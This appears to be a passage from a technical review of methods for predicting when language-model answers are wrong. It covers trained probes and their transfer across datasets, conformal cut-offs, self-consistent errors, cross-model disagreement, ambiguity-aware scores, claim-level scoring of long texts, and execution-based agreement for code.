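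The choice of baseline explains part of the conflict. Four of those seven studies did not compare their method with token probabilities. A probe can lose half its advantage on a new dataset and still beat a weak baseline such as the model's stated confidence. The survey also found that no two studies tested on the same combination of unfamiliar datasets, and that favourable results often came from synthetic data.

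Liu and colleagues compared their method with token probabilities and describe it as robust. They trained one classifier on TriviaQA and another on CoQA, then tested each on the other's test set. The table gives AUROC. The untrained score in each row is the best of several and was chosen after the results were known.

| Model | Test set | Best untrained score | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on the other dataset |
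|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | TriviaQA | 0.862 | 0.882 | 0.861 |
| LLaMA3-8B | TriviaQA | 0.853 | 0.874 | 0.863 |
| LLaMA2-7B | TriviaQA | 0.773 | 0.897 | 0.881 |
| Gemma-7B | CoQA | 0.725 | 0.762 | 0.730 |
| LLaMA3-8B | CoQA | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.725 |
| LLaMA2-7B | CoQA | 0.603 | 0.807 | 0.764 |

The classifiers transfer well in terms of AUROC, which drops by only 0.01 to 0.05 when the training data comes from the other dataset. But for the two newer models, they lose most of their lead over the untrained scores, which averages 0.033 with training data from the same dataset and 0.006 with data from the other one. LLaMA2-7B is the exception. If its large gain comes from spotting long answers that the word-overlap test marks as wrong, the gain should carry over, because Liu and colleagues used the same test on both datasets.

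Their text-only classifier, which reads another model's hidden states, is the fairest comparison with agreement. When trained on one dataset and tested on the other, it scored lower than semantic entropy on TriviaQA for both newer models (0.842 against 0.847, and 0.813 against 0.826) but higher on CoQA (0.702 against 0.674, and 0.710 against 0.684). This is a better result for trained predictors than ProbeDrift's, though TriviaQA and CoQA are also more alike than trivia and news summaries are.

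Classifiers transferred even more easily when only the subject changed. Liu and colleagues split the 57 subjects of MMLU into two groups, trained a classifier on one and tested it on the other. For Gemma-7B, the classifier beat the best untrained score by about 0.08. For LLaMA3-8B, it did so by 0.04 on one group and 0.01 on the other. All these questions have four options and a one-letter answer, so a classifier may be able to learn signs of uncertainty in that format that don't depend on the subject.

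Kapoor and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with ProbeDrift. They trained on 16 benchmarks that did not include MMLU, so even their main result involves some transfer. Their LoRA predictor did about as well on the social sciences as on other subjects, despite almost no social science in its training data. When judging free-text answers, a version trained on multiple-choice questions even beat a probe trained on free text. Their baseline in this experiment was the model's own true-or-false judgement, which is weaker than sequence probability on short answers in some benchmarks. But they also trained on ten times as many examples as Stacey and colleagues, from a wider range of tasks, and adapted the whole model instead of fitting a small network to fixed hidden states.

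One result in ProbeDrift suggests that these differences are not enough on their own. Stacey and colleagues tested a ready-made predictor by Obeso and others that also uses LoRA and was trained on about 10,000 examples, including some from TriviaQA. For Llama, it had a PRR of 0.38 on short answers and −0.02 on long ones. Even on TriviaQA, it scored only 0.37, compared with 0.69 for untrained sequence probability. However, Obeso and others designed it to check individual names and facts within long texts, so short answers were not a fair test of it.

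A predictor trained on many kinds of question may therefore transfer better than ProbeDrift's results imply, especially between exam subjects. Testing Kapoor and colleagues' method on ProbeDrift's test sets and against the same untrained baselines would settle much of the disagreement.

### Cut-offs and error rates

Some systems only need to rank answers. If reviewers have time for 5% of the answers, the system can send them the 5% with the most disagreement, without anyone grading answers in advance. If users are promised a certain error rate, the system needs a cut-off, and choosing one requires graded answers to the same kind of question.

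Suppose a builder has fixed a cut-off and grades a random sample of the accepted answers, wanting to be 95% confident that at most 5% of all accepted answers are wrong. If a sample of $n$ answers contains no errors, the cut-off passes when $0.95^n \le 0.05$, so $n$ must be at least 59. With one error, $n$ must be at least 93, and with four errors, at least 181. A builder who tries several cut-offs on the same sample and keeps the best needs a larger sample, because one of them may pass by luck. Checking a cut-off still takes far fewer labels than the thousand or so that training a predictor seems to require.

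Conformal methods offer another kind of guarantee. They use graded examples to turn any score into a decision rule with a known error rate, and Mbacke and colleagues note that they work with agreement scores and trained confidences alike. Most of them return a set of answers that probably contains the right one, but the same reasoning gives a cut-off for single answers:

1. Grade answers until $n$ wrong ones have turned up, and sort their error scores from lowest to highest.
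2. Choose the largest share $\alpha$ of wrong answers that the system may accept, and let $k$ be $\alpha(n+1)$, rounded down.
3. Accept a new answer only if its error score is below the $k$-th lowest score on the list.

If the next wrong answer comes from the same source as the graded ones, it is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the ranking. The chance that the system accepts it is then at most $k/(n+1)$, which is no more than $\alpha$. For example, with 99 wrong answers and a limit of 10%, the cut-off is the tenth-lowest score. If the model is right 95% of the time, finding 99 wrong answers requires grading about 2,000 answers.

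The guarantee holds for any score, but not every score is useful. Suppose the repeated answers are unanimous for 40 of the 99 errors. Those 40 have a disagreement score of zero, so the tenth-lowest score is also zero. No answer can score below that, so the system has to reject everything. Accepting even the unanimous answers would mean letting through about 40% of the errors.

Both guarantees fail when the questions change, even if the predictor separates right answers from wrong ones just as well as before. In Stacey and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5 judged 7% of answers to be wrong on SciQ and 37.5% on TriviaQA. If a predictor flagged 70% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones on both datasets, 2.7% of the accepted answers would be wrong on SciQ and 18% on TriviaQA.

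The same score can also mean different things on different datasets. In Mbacke and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.021 on SciQ, 0.322 on Natural Questions and 0.325 on SimpleQA. Temperature scaling with labels from the same dataset reduced the ECE to 0.016 on Natural Questions but only to 0.183 on SimpleQA. The remaining error probably reflects a limit of the method. Applied to a single confidence $p$, temperature scaling divides $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ by $\tau$, which can move $p$ towards 0.5 but never past it. If GPT-4.1 gets fewer than half of the questions right and still states confidences above 0.5, no temperature can make its confidence match its accuracy. A fitted logistic curve can, because it also has an intercept that shifts all the scores up or down.

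A predictor can still rank answers well on a new task when its confidences are badly calibrated. Kapoor and colleagues applied their trained predictors to 62 easy programming problems, although the training data contained no code. Compared with the model's own true-or-false judgement, AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.80 for LLaMA-2-7B, from 0.66 to 0.85 for Mistral-7B and from 0.47 to 0.70 for the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B. The LLaMA-2-7B result is based on only two correct solutions, so its standard error is at least 0.1. ECE improved from 0.70 to 0.21 for Mistral-7B but got slightly worse for the other two models. The instruction-tuned Mistral solved 21% of the problems, and its ECE of 0.56 implies an average confidence of up to 0.77. Any cut-off that suited exam questions would have accepted many incorrect programs.

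Agreement scores have the same problem. For instruction-tuned models with chain of thought, Nakkiran and colleagues' results imply that an answer shared by eight of ten samples is, on average, more than 80% likely to be right on GSM8K and less than 80% likely on OpenMathInstruct-2. A single cut-off would be too strict for the grade-school maths in GSM8K and too lenient for the harder maths in OpenMathInstruct-2, and a developer without labels could not tell which dataset new problems resemble.

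## Tests on repeated errors and on questions with several good answers

A system that accepts an answer whenever the samples agree lets through every wrong answer that the model repeats. It also rejects good answers when a question has several.

### Detecting errors that never vary

Tan and colleagues tested nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on science questions from SciQ and trivia questions from TriviaQA. An error was self-consistent if the model repeated it in its greedy answer and all 15 samples. Other errors became rarer as model size increased, but self-consistent errors did not, and sometimes became slightly more common.

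They then tested error predictors on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each model and dataset, they built two sets with the same number of wrong answers and the same number of right ones. Every error was self-consistent in one set, and none was in the other. The table gives AUROC averaged over the eight combinations of model and dataset.

| Predictor | Self-consistent errors | Range | Other errors |
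|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.36–0.54 | 0.88 |
| Average token probability | 0.56 | 0.46–0.63 | 0.75 |
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.53–0.75 | 0.79 |
| Probe, trained on the other dataset | 0.75 | 0.69–0.79 | 0.89 |
| Probe, trained on the same dataset | 0.81 | 0.75–0.86 | 0.91 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost directly from the definition of a self-consistent error, because the ten samples used to compute the entropy will nearly always agree on such an error too. This keeps AUROC close to 0.5 or below it. Two of the eight values are slightly higher (0.52 and 0.54), which can happen when a few of the ten samples differ. The 0.88 overstates how well semantic entropy detects errors, since the second set leaves out exactly the errors it misses.

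The selection also makes token probability less useful, because an answer that appears 16 times in a row usually has a high probability. P(True) and the probes are a fairer test, as neither has to follow the agreement between samples. Both did worse on self-consistent errors but stayed well above chance. Tan and colleagues take the drop as a sign that a model's own hidden states do not contain enough information to detect these errors. That seems too pessimistic, given that one probe reached 0.81. However, it helped the probes that every error in their training sets was self-consistent. A probe trained on an ordinary mix of errors might miss more of the self-consistent ones, and to build a set like theirs, a developer has to sample each question 15 times as well as grade it.

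AUROC is an average over wrong answers, so these figures can be used to roughly estimate it for any mix of the two kinds of error. If 40% of a model's errors are self-consistent, semantic entropy would score about 0.71 and the same-dataset probe 0.87. If 80% are, semantic entropy would drop to 0.55 and the probe only to 0.83. Whether agreement is a usable predictor therefore depends mostly on how common self-consistent errors are.

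### How often current models repeat their errors

Repeated errors account for nearly all errors on one exam, the LSAT, which is the American law school admission test. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports five samples per question. On an official test of 77 questions, frontier models gave the same answer five times on 92–97% of the questions, and their few errors were identical in all five samples. On a larger collection, majority voting corrected GPT-5's first answer on only 18 of 1,037 questions. Small models were unanimous on 35–45% of questions and gained 4 to 5 percentage points from voting. Agreement could therefore flag hardly any of the frontier models' few errors on this exam.

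Agreement was a less reliable sign of correctness on harder questions. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed GPQA Diamond answers that 53 participants on a graduate course had collected from the GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples per question. GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement on 77% of the questions, and 48% of those agreed answers were wrong. Its majority answer was wrong on 52% of all the questions, so high agreement barely lowered the chance of error. Ding's figures imply that about 71% of GPT-4.1's errors had high agreement, compared with 46% for the smaller GPT-4.1-mini on the same questions.

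To test whether the pattern held for another provider's models, Ding also drew ten samples from each of three Claude models on 48 of the questions. Claude Opus 4.7's samples agreed with each other the most, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 was slightly more accurate, and agreement among its samples distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better.

Two studies from autumn 2026 repeated each question under different conditions instead of resampling an identical prompt. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) had models label legal documents under twelve conditions. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) presented each of 1,700 multiple-choice questions eight times, with the options in different orders.

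| Model | Task | Agreement required | Agreed answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Legal labels | 12 of 12 | 21% (6 of 28) |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | Legal labels | 12 of 12 | 14% (11 of 77) |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Reordered options | 8 of 8 | 18% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Reordered options | 8 of 8 | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPQA Diamond | 8 of 10 | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPQA Diamond | 8 of 10 | 36% |
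| GPT-4.1 | GPQA Diamond | 40 of 50 | 48% |

These rates can't be used to rank the models, because the tasks differ in difficulty and some samples are tiny. The rate for Astra has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. Every task also has a fixed set of options or labels, which makes repeating a wrong answer easier than in free text. But the rates show that even answers that agree across twelve conditions can have an error rate that would be unacceptable in legal work.

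Some of the repeated errors may be mistakes in the answer key. If a key is wrong, a good model will contradict it every time and appear to make a self-consistent error. Ding mentions a question for which the key lists B, but GPT-4.1 and all three Claude models answered D. All four models missed six of the 46 questions they shared. If the key was wrong on all six and Opus was confident each time, its rate in the table would fall from 36% to about 21%. Faulty keys could also explain part of the plateau that Tan and colleagues found, since using a larger model does not correct the reference answers. They checked 300 of the automatic grades by hand and found one mistake, but such a check can miss errors in the reference answers.

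Agreement between answers can still save computation when it is a poor predictor of correctness. In Ding's data, stopping once a consensus formed reduced the number of samples per question from 50 to about 20, with the same share of wrong majority answers. Sending questions with low agreement to a stronger model worked badly, because GPT-4.1 was no more accurate than GPT-4.1-mini on these questions. The best version of this method reached 36% accuracy, compared with 40% for using GPT-4.1-mini for every question.

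### Causes of repeated errors

Tan and colleagues suggest two causes, misconceptions common in the training data and biases from supervised training, but test neither. Other researchers have tested some simpler explanations.

When Ding shuffled the answer options on 48 GPQA questions, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy dropped from 50% to 29%, and GPT-4.1's from 46% to 39%. GPT-4.1's majority vote went to the same option in every order on 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1-mini's on 35%. Both models chose D about 15% of the time whatever it contained. Part of what looks like confidence on multiple-choice questions is therefore a preference for certain positions, which a developer can expose without drawing extra samples by shuffling the options between samples. Shuffling does not remove all repeated errors. The figures in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* imply that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next chose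 the same wrong option in all eight orders on about 8% of the questions, and GLM-5.3-Flash on 6%.

Written reasoning may also make wrong answers more alike. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) looks at problems on which some samples were right, but fewer than half. A vote can still pick the right answer if the wrong samples are scattered over several alternatives. The vote was right on 9.8% of such problems for reasoning models and 14.4% for other models, which suggests that the reasoning models' wrong answers were less scattered. The evidence is weak, because there were few such problems for reasoning models (47–107, against 121–154 for the others).

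The evidence on how post-training affects self-consistent errors is indirect. Ding suspects that reinforcement learning from human feedback concentrates a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right, but did not test this. Nakkiran and colleagues ran the closest experiment, comparing three versions of Mistral-7B. They found that preference optimization worsened calibration, but they did not count self-consistent errors.

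None of these studies altered the training data to test whether a misconception in it produces a repeated error. However, separately trained models often make the same mistake, which supports this explanation. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examines six problems on which four models all agreed on an answer that the grader marked wrong. Two were grading mistakes. In a third, all four models gave an energy of 1,900 kJ/mol where the answer key had 11.44 kJ/g, the same quantity per gram. The paper counts this as a real error due to a shared convention, though a chemist might well accept the answer. In a fourth, all four models identified the right molecule but left out the same details of its three-dimensional structure.

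The prompt can also cause repeated errors. The abstention filter, for example, failed on contradictory documents because the model followed the same document every time. Forcing an early answer can have the same effect. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) describes interrupting a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model partway through maths problems to ask for its answer. Two annotators examined 134 cases in which these queries agreed on a wrong answer. They judged that the model had settled on that answer in only 24.6% of cases and had not yet converged on any answer in 56.7%. The other 18.7% were artefacts of the output format. Letting the model finish might have corrected many of these errors, so they are weak evidence of what it would answer after full reasoning.

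### Asking a different model

If a repeated error is specific to one model, a second model may help detect it. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. This figure may overstate how much a second model helps. Llama is five times larger, so it probably answered many of the questions correctly, and an error it made in 14 of 15 samples would not count as shared.

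Their remedy is to have a second model read the question and the first model's answer, train a probe on the second model's hidden states, and average its score with that of a probe on the first model, using a weight chosen on validation data. On self-consistent errors, this raised average AUROC from 0.81 to 0.86 with training data from the same dataset and from 0.75 to 0.83 with training data from the other dataset. For answers by Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ, even second models with 3 billion parameters helped slightly, but larger ones helped more. With Qwen2.5-72B as the second model, the best results came from giving the first model's probe zero weight. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the second model's greater knowledge rather than from its being a different model.

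This method needs graded answers and an open model. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, need only text. They start from the degree score, the average dissimilarity between answers $r$ from the model under test. They then compute the average dissimilarity between its answers and the answers $q$ of other models, and subtract:

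$$U_{\text{own}} = 1 - \overline{s(r, r')}, \qquad U_{\text{total}} = 1 - \overline{s(r, q)}, \qquad U_{\text{cross}} = U_{\text{total}} - U_{\text{own}}$$

Suppose a model always dates a bridge to 1915, while three of four other models always answer 1912 and the fourth always answers 1915. If different years have a similarity of 0, $U_{\text{own}}$ is 0 and $U_{\text{total}}$ is 0.75. The total measures only how far the model's answers differ from those of other models. Hamidieh and colleagues describe it as the sum of two kinds of uncertainty, but the model's disagreement with itself cancels out of that sum.

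The test compared two answers from each of five models with ten answers from one model, so both scores used ten samples. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. The total score had a higher average AUROC than the degree score on all ten tasks, by 0.15 on HotpotQA, 0.14 on CoQA and 0.13 on translation from German. The method is meant for cases where a model's own answers agree but are wrong. Among the 5% of answers with the least disagreement within a model, wrong answers differed more from other models' answers than right ones did. With larger models on SimpleQA, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models are old by late 2026 standards.

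The improvement was small on TruthfulQA. When a system rejected the most doubtful 20% of answers, accuracy on the rest was 73% with the total score and 75% with the degree score. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute the small gains on some tasks to questions with several valid answers. Another likely reason on TruthfulQA is that its questions target popular misconceptions, which different models may well have learned from similar text.

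Other studies confirm that models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and four options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. On the other, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks. More accurate models chose the same wrong option more often, even after controlling for whether they came from the same developer.

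Part of this overlap comes from the questions. One wrong option is often more tempting than the others, so even unrelated models would choose it more than a third of the time. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) estimates how tempting each option is from the choices of other models and subtracts the agreement this would produce. For 38 models on ten benchmarks, the excess agreement that remained averaged roughly 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. Whatever the cause of the agreement, an error predictor that compares two models' answers will miss an error when both choose the same wrong option.

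The number of errors a second model can catch depends on how often it answers those questions correctly and how often it repeats the first model's wrong answers. In the earlier example, 80 of the model's 800 unanimous answers are wrong. Suppose a second model answers half of those 80 questions correctly and gives the same wrong answer as the first on 60% of the other 40. Checking for disagreement then flags 56 of the 80 errors. If the second model also errs on 10% of the 720 questions that the first got right, 72 correct answers are flagged too, so 44% of the flagged answers are wrong, compared with 10% of all the unanimous answers. But if the second model gets only a tenth of the 80 questions right, which is plausible when the questions are hard for every model, the check flags only about 37 of the errors.

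A second model that makes different errors is hard to find. In MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, Hamidieh recommends using models trained by different companies. But in Kim and colleagues' data, sharing a company raised agreement on errors by only 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second, so switching companies leaves most of the overlap. In Ding's smaller comparison, when GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 50–71% of the time, compared with the 27–38% that each model's preference for certain letters would predict.

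Tieman and Markou propose choosing pairs of models by writing style instead. They collected 50 replies from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much better two models' replies compress together than apart. They corrected for the characters each model uses by repeating the measurement on scrambled text. The pairs that differed most by this measure had about half the excess agreement on errors of the pairs that differed least (0.086 against 0.167). Distance in meaning, measured with embeddings, made no difference. The method needs no graded answers, but the link between style and agreement on errors is weak. The rank correlation averaged −0.22 after controlling for accuracy and distance in meaning, and the interval included zero on six of the ten benchmarks. Tieman and Markou did not test whether a pair chosen this way detects more errors.

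Using many models does not solve the problem either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) finds that when models miss a question, they choose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model (90.5%), although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. Minority answers could still help predict errors, but the paper reports only the accuracy of the vote.

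### When disagreement is not an error

Ask a model "What is a date?" ten times, and it may describe a day in the calendar five times, a fruit three times and a romantic meeting twice. The entropy is 1.03 nats, although every answer is good. Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Variability Need Not Imply Error*, use this question to argue for a different score, which they call PROBAR. A judge model decides whether each of $N$ sampled answers is adequate, meaning right under some reasonable reading of the question, and the score is the share that pass:

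$$\text{PROBAR} = \frac{\text{number of adequate answers}}{N}$$

PROBAR is 1 for the ten answers about dates. If a model repeats the same nonsense ten times, both entropy and PROBAR are 0. PROBAR can therefore, in principle, detect both cases in which agreement between answers is a poor guide to correctness.

The tests of PROBAR used OPT models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters and ten samples per prompt. The tasks were answering questions about a passage (half of them ambiguous), answering 1,070 ambiguous factual questions from AmbigQA, and guessing the next word of a text, where people give many different answers. PROBAR had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy in almost every case, including on unambiguous questions. The main exception was OPT-13B on AmbigQA, where PROBAR did not beat the other scores.

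A better entailment model would not have closed the gap between semantic entropy and PROBAR. Ilia and Aziz grouped the answers to 50 ambiguous questions by hand, which gave semantic entropy perfect groups, and PROBAR still did better with its automatic judge. On AmbigQA, the OPT models mostly varied their wording and rarely answered different readings of the question. Semantic entropy therefore had few good answers to reject, which explains the result more simply than ambiguity does.

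Some of PROBAR's advantage comes from the judge. Ilia and Aziz used Mistral-Nemo, a newer model than the ones it judged, and gave it different instructions for each task. The judge can compare an answer with the text when the question is about a passage, but for AmbigQA it must rely on its own knowledge, so it will accept a wrong answer if it makes the same error. PROBAR is in effect a check by a second model, and is just as vulnerable to correlated errors.

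Another approach is to find out where the disagreement comes from. Ilia and Aziz describe a 2023 method by Hou and others that adds clarifications to the question and samples answers to each version. If $A$ is the answer and $C$ the clarification, entropy splits into two parts:

$$H(A) = I(A;C) + H(A \mid C)$$

The first part, the mutual information, is the disagreement that clarifying the question removes. The second is the average disagreement that remains. For example, a model that splits evenly between granite and mafic rock when asked about the Earth's crust might answer "granite" every time for the continents and "mafic rock" every time for the ocean floor. All 0.69 nats of entropy then belong to the first part, and none reflects uncertainty about the answer once the question is clear. If a model splits evenly between 1912 and 1915 for the date of a bridge, and keeps doing so under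 every clarification, all 0.69 nats belong to the second part. The method needs a full set of samples for every clarification, and it works only if the clarifications cover the ambiguity. When the model gives the same wrong answer every time under every clarification, both parts are zero.

Hamidieh and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Abbasi Yadkori and others that adds the model's earlier answers to the prompt, asks the question again, and looks for inconsistencies in the probabilities. The method doesn't require writing clarifications. Its reported gains are mainly on questions with several correct answers, and it does little for ordinary questions with one.

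Comparing models could also separate ambiguity from ignorance, but the results so far are poor. If every model splits evenly between the same two good answers, $U_{\text{own}}$ and $U_{\text{total}}$ are both 0.5 and $U_{\text{cross}}$ is correctly 0. But models that guess evenly between the same two wrong answers get the same scores, and models that each consistently give a different good answer get a high $U_{\text{cross}}$ even though none is wrong. On AmbigQA, accuracy after rejecting the most uncertain 20% of answers was 53.2% with $U_{\text{cross}}$ alone, compared with 59.5% with the degree score and 60.2% with $U_{\text{total}}$. Across tasks, $U_{\text{cross}}$ was least informative where models succeeded on different questions, as in news summarization, where many summaries are acceptable.

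Disagreement among a model's answers can be a misleading sign of error even when each question has one right answer. In the 2023 experiments by Ngu and colleagues, greater disagreement sometimes went with fewer failures on tasks the model usually got wrong. Clarifying the question or allowing several good answers would not correct for that, but a judge that examines each answer might.

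## Applied studies of long texts, code and agents

To use a consistency score on long texts or code, a builder first has to decide what counts as the same answer. Two biographies of the same person rarely match word for word, and two programs can differ in every line yet do the same thing. The decision is even harder for an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps by calling tools such as a search engine, because the builder could compare its final answers, its individual actions or its whole runs.

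### Claims in long texts

Scores that compare whole answers tend to fail on long texts. In Stacey and colleagues' tests, untrained scores were close to chance on answers that averaged only 37 words. One remedy is to split a reply into claims, each stating a single fact, and score every claim separately. Bouchard and colleagues compared several ways of doing this in February 2026. The simplest has three steps:

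1. A language model splits the reply into claims.
2. The original model writes ten more replies to the same prompt.
3. An entailment model estimates how likely each of the ten replies is to imply the claim, and the average is the claim's confidence score.

This average counts a reply that omits a fact, such as a birthplace, as evidence against that fact, whereas the SelfCheckGPT formula ignores omissions. Counting omissions seems better, since plain entailment had a higher AUROC than the SelfCheckGPT formula in all ten combinations of model and dataset.

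The test used 500 biographies and 400 texts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Five models wrote them, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded each claim against the Wikipedia article on the topic, and judged 65–79% of claims correct, depending on the model. The table gives AUROC averaged over the five models. It uses the best variant of each method for each model, which slightly inflates all the figures.

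| What the method compares | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Each claim with the other replies | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| All claims and replies, linked in a graph | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Repeated answers to a question made from each claim | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Each sentence with the other replies | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Each sentence with the closest sentence in each reply | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Repeated answers to questions made from each sentence | 0.67 | 0.59 |

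Scoring claims instead of sentences raised AUROC by about 0.08, while replacing the simple average with a graph made almost no difference. Sentences contained about five claims on average, so a single score for a sentence has to cover both its right and wrong parts.

Turning claims into questions failed because a question can have several correct answers, a problem that also affects short answers. For example, a model may turn the claim that Katherine Ryan was an actor into the question "What was her profession?" She is also a comedian, a writer and a presenter, so the answers can vary without any being wrong. Asking "Was she an actor?" avoids this but gives the answer away. For a reply with 25 claims, the method also needs 176 additional model calls, compared with 31 for the graph and 11 for the simple average. Using five extra replies instead of ten gave nearly the same accuracy and would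 reduce the simple average's calls to 6.

The science and geography topics all have long Wikipedia articles, so the models may know them about equally well. Part of the higher AUROC on the biographies could come from separating familiar people from obscure ones, which is easier than finding the wrong claim in an otherwise correct text.

Bouchard and colleagues also tested how well each score predicts the share of correct facts in a whole biography. The average claim score correlated with that share at 0.67 on average. Semantic entropy over whole replies reached 0.37, probably because two long biographies rarely imply each other in full, so almost every reply forms its own group. BERTScore, which measures text similarity by matching words through their embeddings, reached 0.59 without splitting the biographies into claims. Length-normalized sequence probability correlated with the share of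 correct facts for the two GPT models (0.56 and 0.47) but barely did for the two Gemini models (0.03 for both).

A consistency score therefore lost much of its accuracy on long texts and regained it when the method compared claims. Comparing claims requires knowledge of the text's form but not its subject, since the same procedure worked on biographies and texts about mountains without labels. The procedure assumes that the text consists of checkable facts. Legal arguments and advice may not divide easily into such facts, and the researchers excluded subjective claims from their claim-level results.

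A system can also use claim scores to edit a reply. When the researchers removed the less certain half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's claims about people, the share of correct claims rose from 72% to about 90%. Out of every 100 claims, this removed about 23 of the 28 errors, but also about 27 of the 72 correct claims. A language model then rewrites the reply from the remaining claims. Bouchard and colleagues warn that the rewritten reply sounds more confident than the original because readers no longer see the doubtful claims.

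### Agreement between programs

Similar text is a poor sign that two programs do the same thing. *Code-MUE* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that returns the largest number in a list. Changing one ">" to "<" makes it return the smallest. The two versions have almost identical text, and CodeBERT, an embedding model for code, also gives them similar embeddings. Conversely, two correct sorting functions may have very little text in common.

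Ren and colleagues therefore compare programs by running them. They sample 100 programs for each problem and run them all on up to 20 shared inputs. The similarity of two programs is the share of inputs on which they return the same value or fail with the same type of error. This method doesn't require knowing the correct outputs.

Suppose the inputs are an empty list, [4], [3, 7, 5] and [2, 9]. The largest-number and smallest-number functions both fail on the empty list and both return 4 for [4], but they differ on the other two inputs, so their similarity is 0.5. With only the first two inputs, they would look identical. To avoid this, Ren and colleagues take half of the inputs from a list of edge cases for each data type, such as zero and the empty string, and have a language model write the other half as typical inputs for the task.

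They then divide the matrix of similarities by the number of programs $N$ and compute an entropy from the eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ of the result:

$$U = -\frac{1}{\ln N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \lambda_k \ln \lambda_k$$

If every similarity is 0 or 1 and the programs fall into clear groups, the nonzero eigenvalues equal the groups' shares of the programs. Ten programs in groups of six, three and one then have an entropy of 0.90 nats, the same as ten short answers split that way, or 0.39 after dividing by $\ln 10$. The improvement over older scores thus comes mainly from how the method measures similarity. The eigenvalues matter when programs agree on some inputs but not on others.

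Running programs requires some task knowledge. The builder has to know the programming language and the type of input, provide a protected environment, and set a time limit for each program (five seconds here). The method also assumes that each input has one correct output. If a problem asks for any shortest route through a maze, correct programs may return different routes, and the score counts this as disagreement.

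The experiments covered eight models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, on completing, writing, repairing and translating code. AUROC exceeded 0.85 on several benchmarks, and the score outperformed scores based on text or embeddings. These AUROCs measure how well the score predicts whether at least one of the 100 programs passes the tests. A problem that the model solves once in 100 attempts counts as solved, although a user who receives one program would almost certainly get a wrong one. The figures are therefore not comparable with an AUROC for individual answers.

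Ren and colleagues also report rank correlations with correctness as strong as −0.98. When each outcome is either right or wrong and no two scores are tied, a rank correlation cannot be stronger than −0.87. The −0.98 may therefore describe pass rates averaged over many programs.

Other methods use different tests of whether two programs agree. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (Sharma and David, 2025) groups programs by symbolic execution, which analyses a program's behaviour for whole classes of inputs at once. Ren and colleagues consider such methods too demanding or too tied to one language for general use. *Functional Entropy* (2026) uses a judge model to decide whether programs are equivalent, which avoids running them but can put programs in the wrong group. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026)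 argues that a score should also reflect how much the outputs differ, so that two programs whose prices differ by one cent count as closer than two whose prices differ by a factor of ten.

### Token probabilities, tests and probes for code

Another way to use execution is to have the model write tests for its own program. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) compares this method with agreement and token probabilities on 2,664 Python problems, using five open models with 14 to 32 billion parameters. A program counted as correct if it passed the problem's official tests, which the models never saw.

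The study's token score is the average entropy at the five highest-entropy positions, since one wrong operator can break a program. For the self-written tests, the model writes ten inputs and predicts their outputs, and the error score is the share of these tests that the program fails. A third score measures agreement among ten solution plans written in plain language.

For Qwen3-14B, agreement between the texts of sampled programs had an average AUROC of 0.728 and took 7.1 seconds per problem on HumanEval. The token score matched this AUROC in 2.3 seconds. The self-written tests, a more task-specific method, were both more accurate and faster than text agreement. They took 3.1 seconds, and the published figures for the four benchmarks imply an average AUROC of 0.763.

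A weighted combination of the token score, self-written tests and plans averaged 0.776 over all five models, compared with 0.696 for the best method borrowed from ordinary text. For Qwen3-14B it reached 0.800. The paper reports a gain of 0.072 over the best single signal, but that is the gain over the token score; the gain over self-written tests is 0.037. The tests also contributed most with Qwen3-Coder-30B on MBPP, a collection of basic Python problems. Leaving them out lowered AUROC from 0.748 to 0.617, whereas leaving out agreement between plans lowered it only to 0.739.

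Code-specific knowledge thus restored accuracy that text agreement had lost, without requiring graded answers. It is less clear which use of execution works best, because *Code Is More Than Text* does not test agreement on shared inputs, and Ren and colleagues do not evaluate self-written tests. Self-written tests can also miss repeated errors, because a model that always misreads a problem will probably write tests with the wrong expected outputs too.

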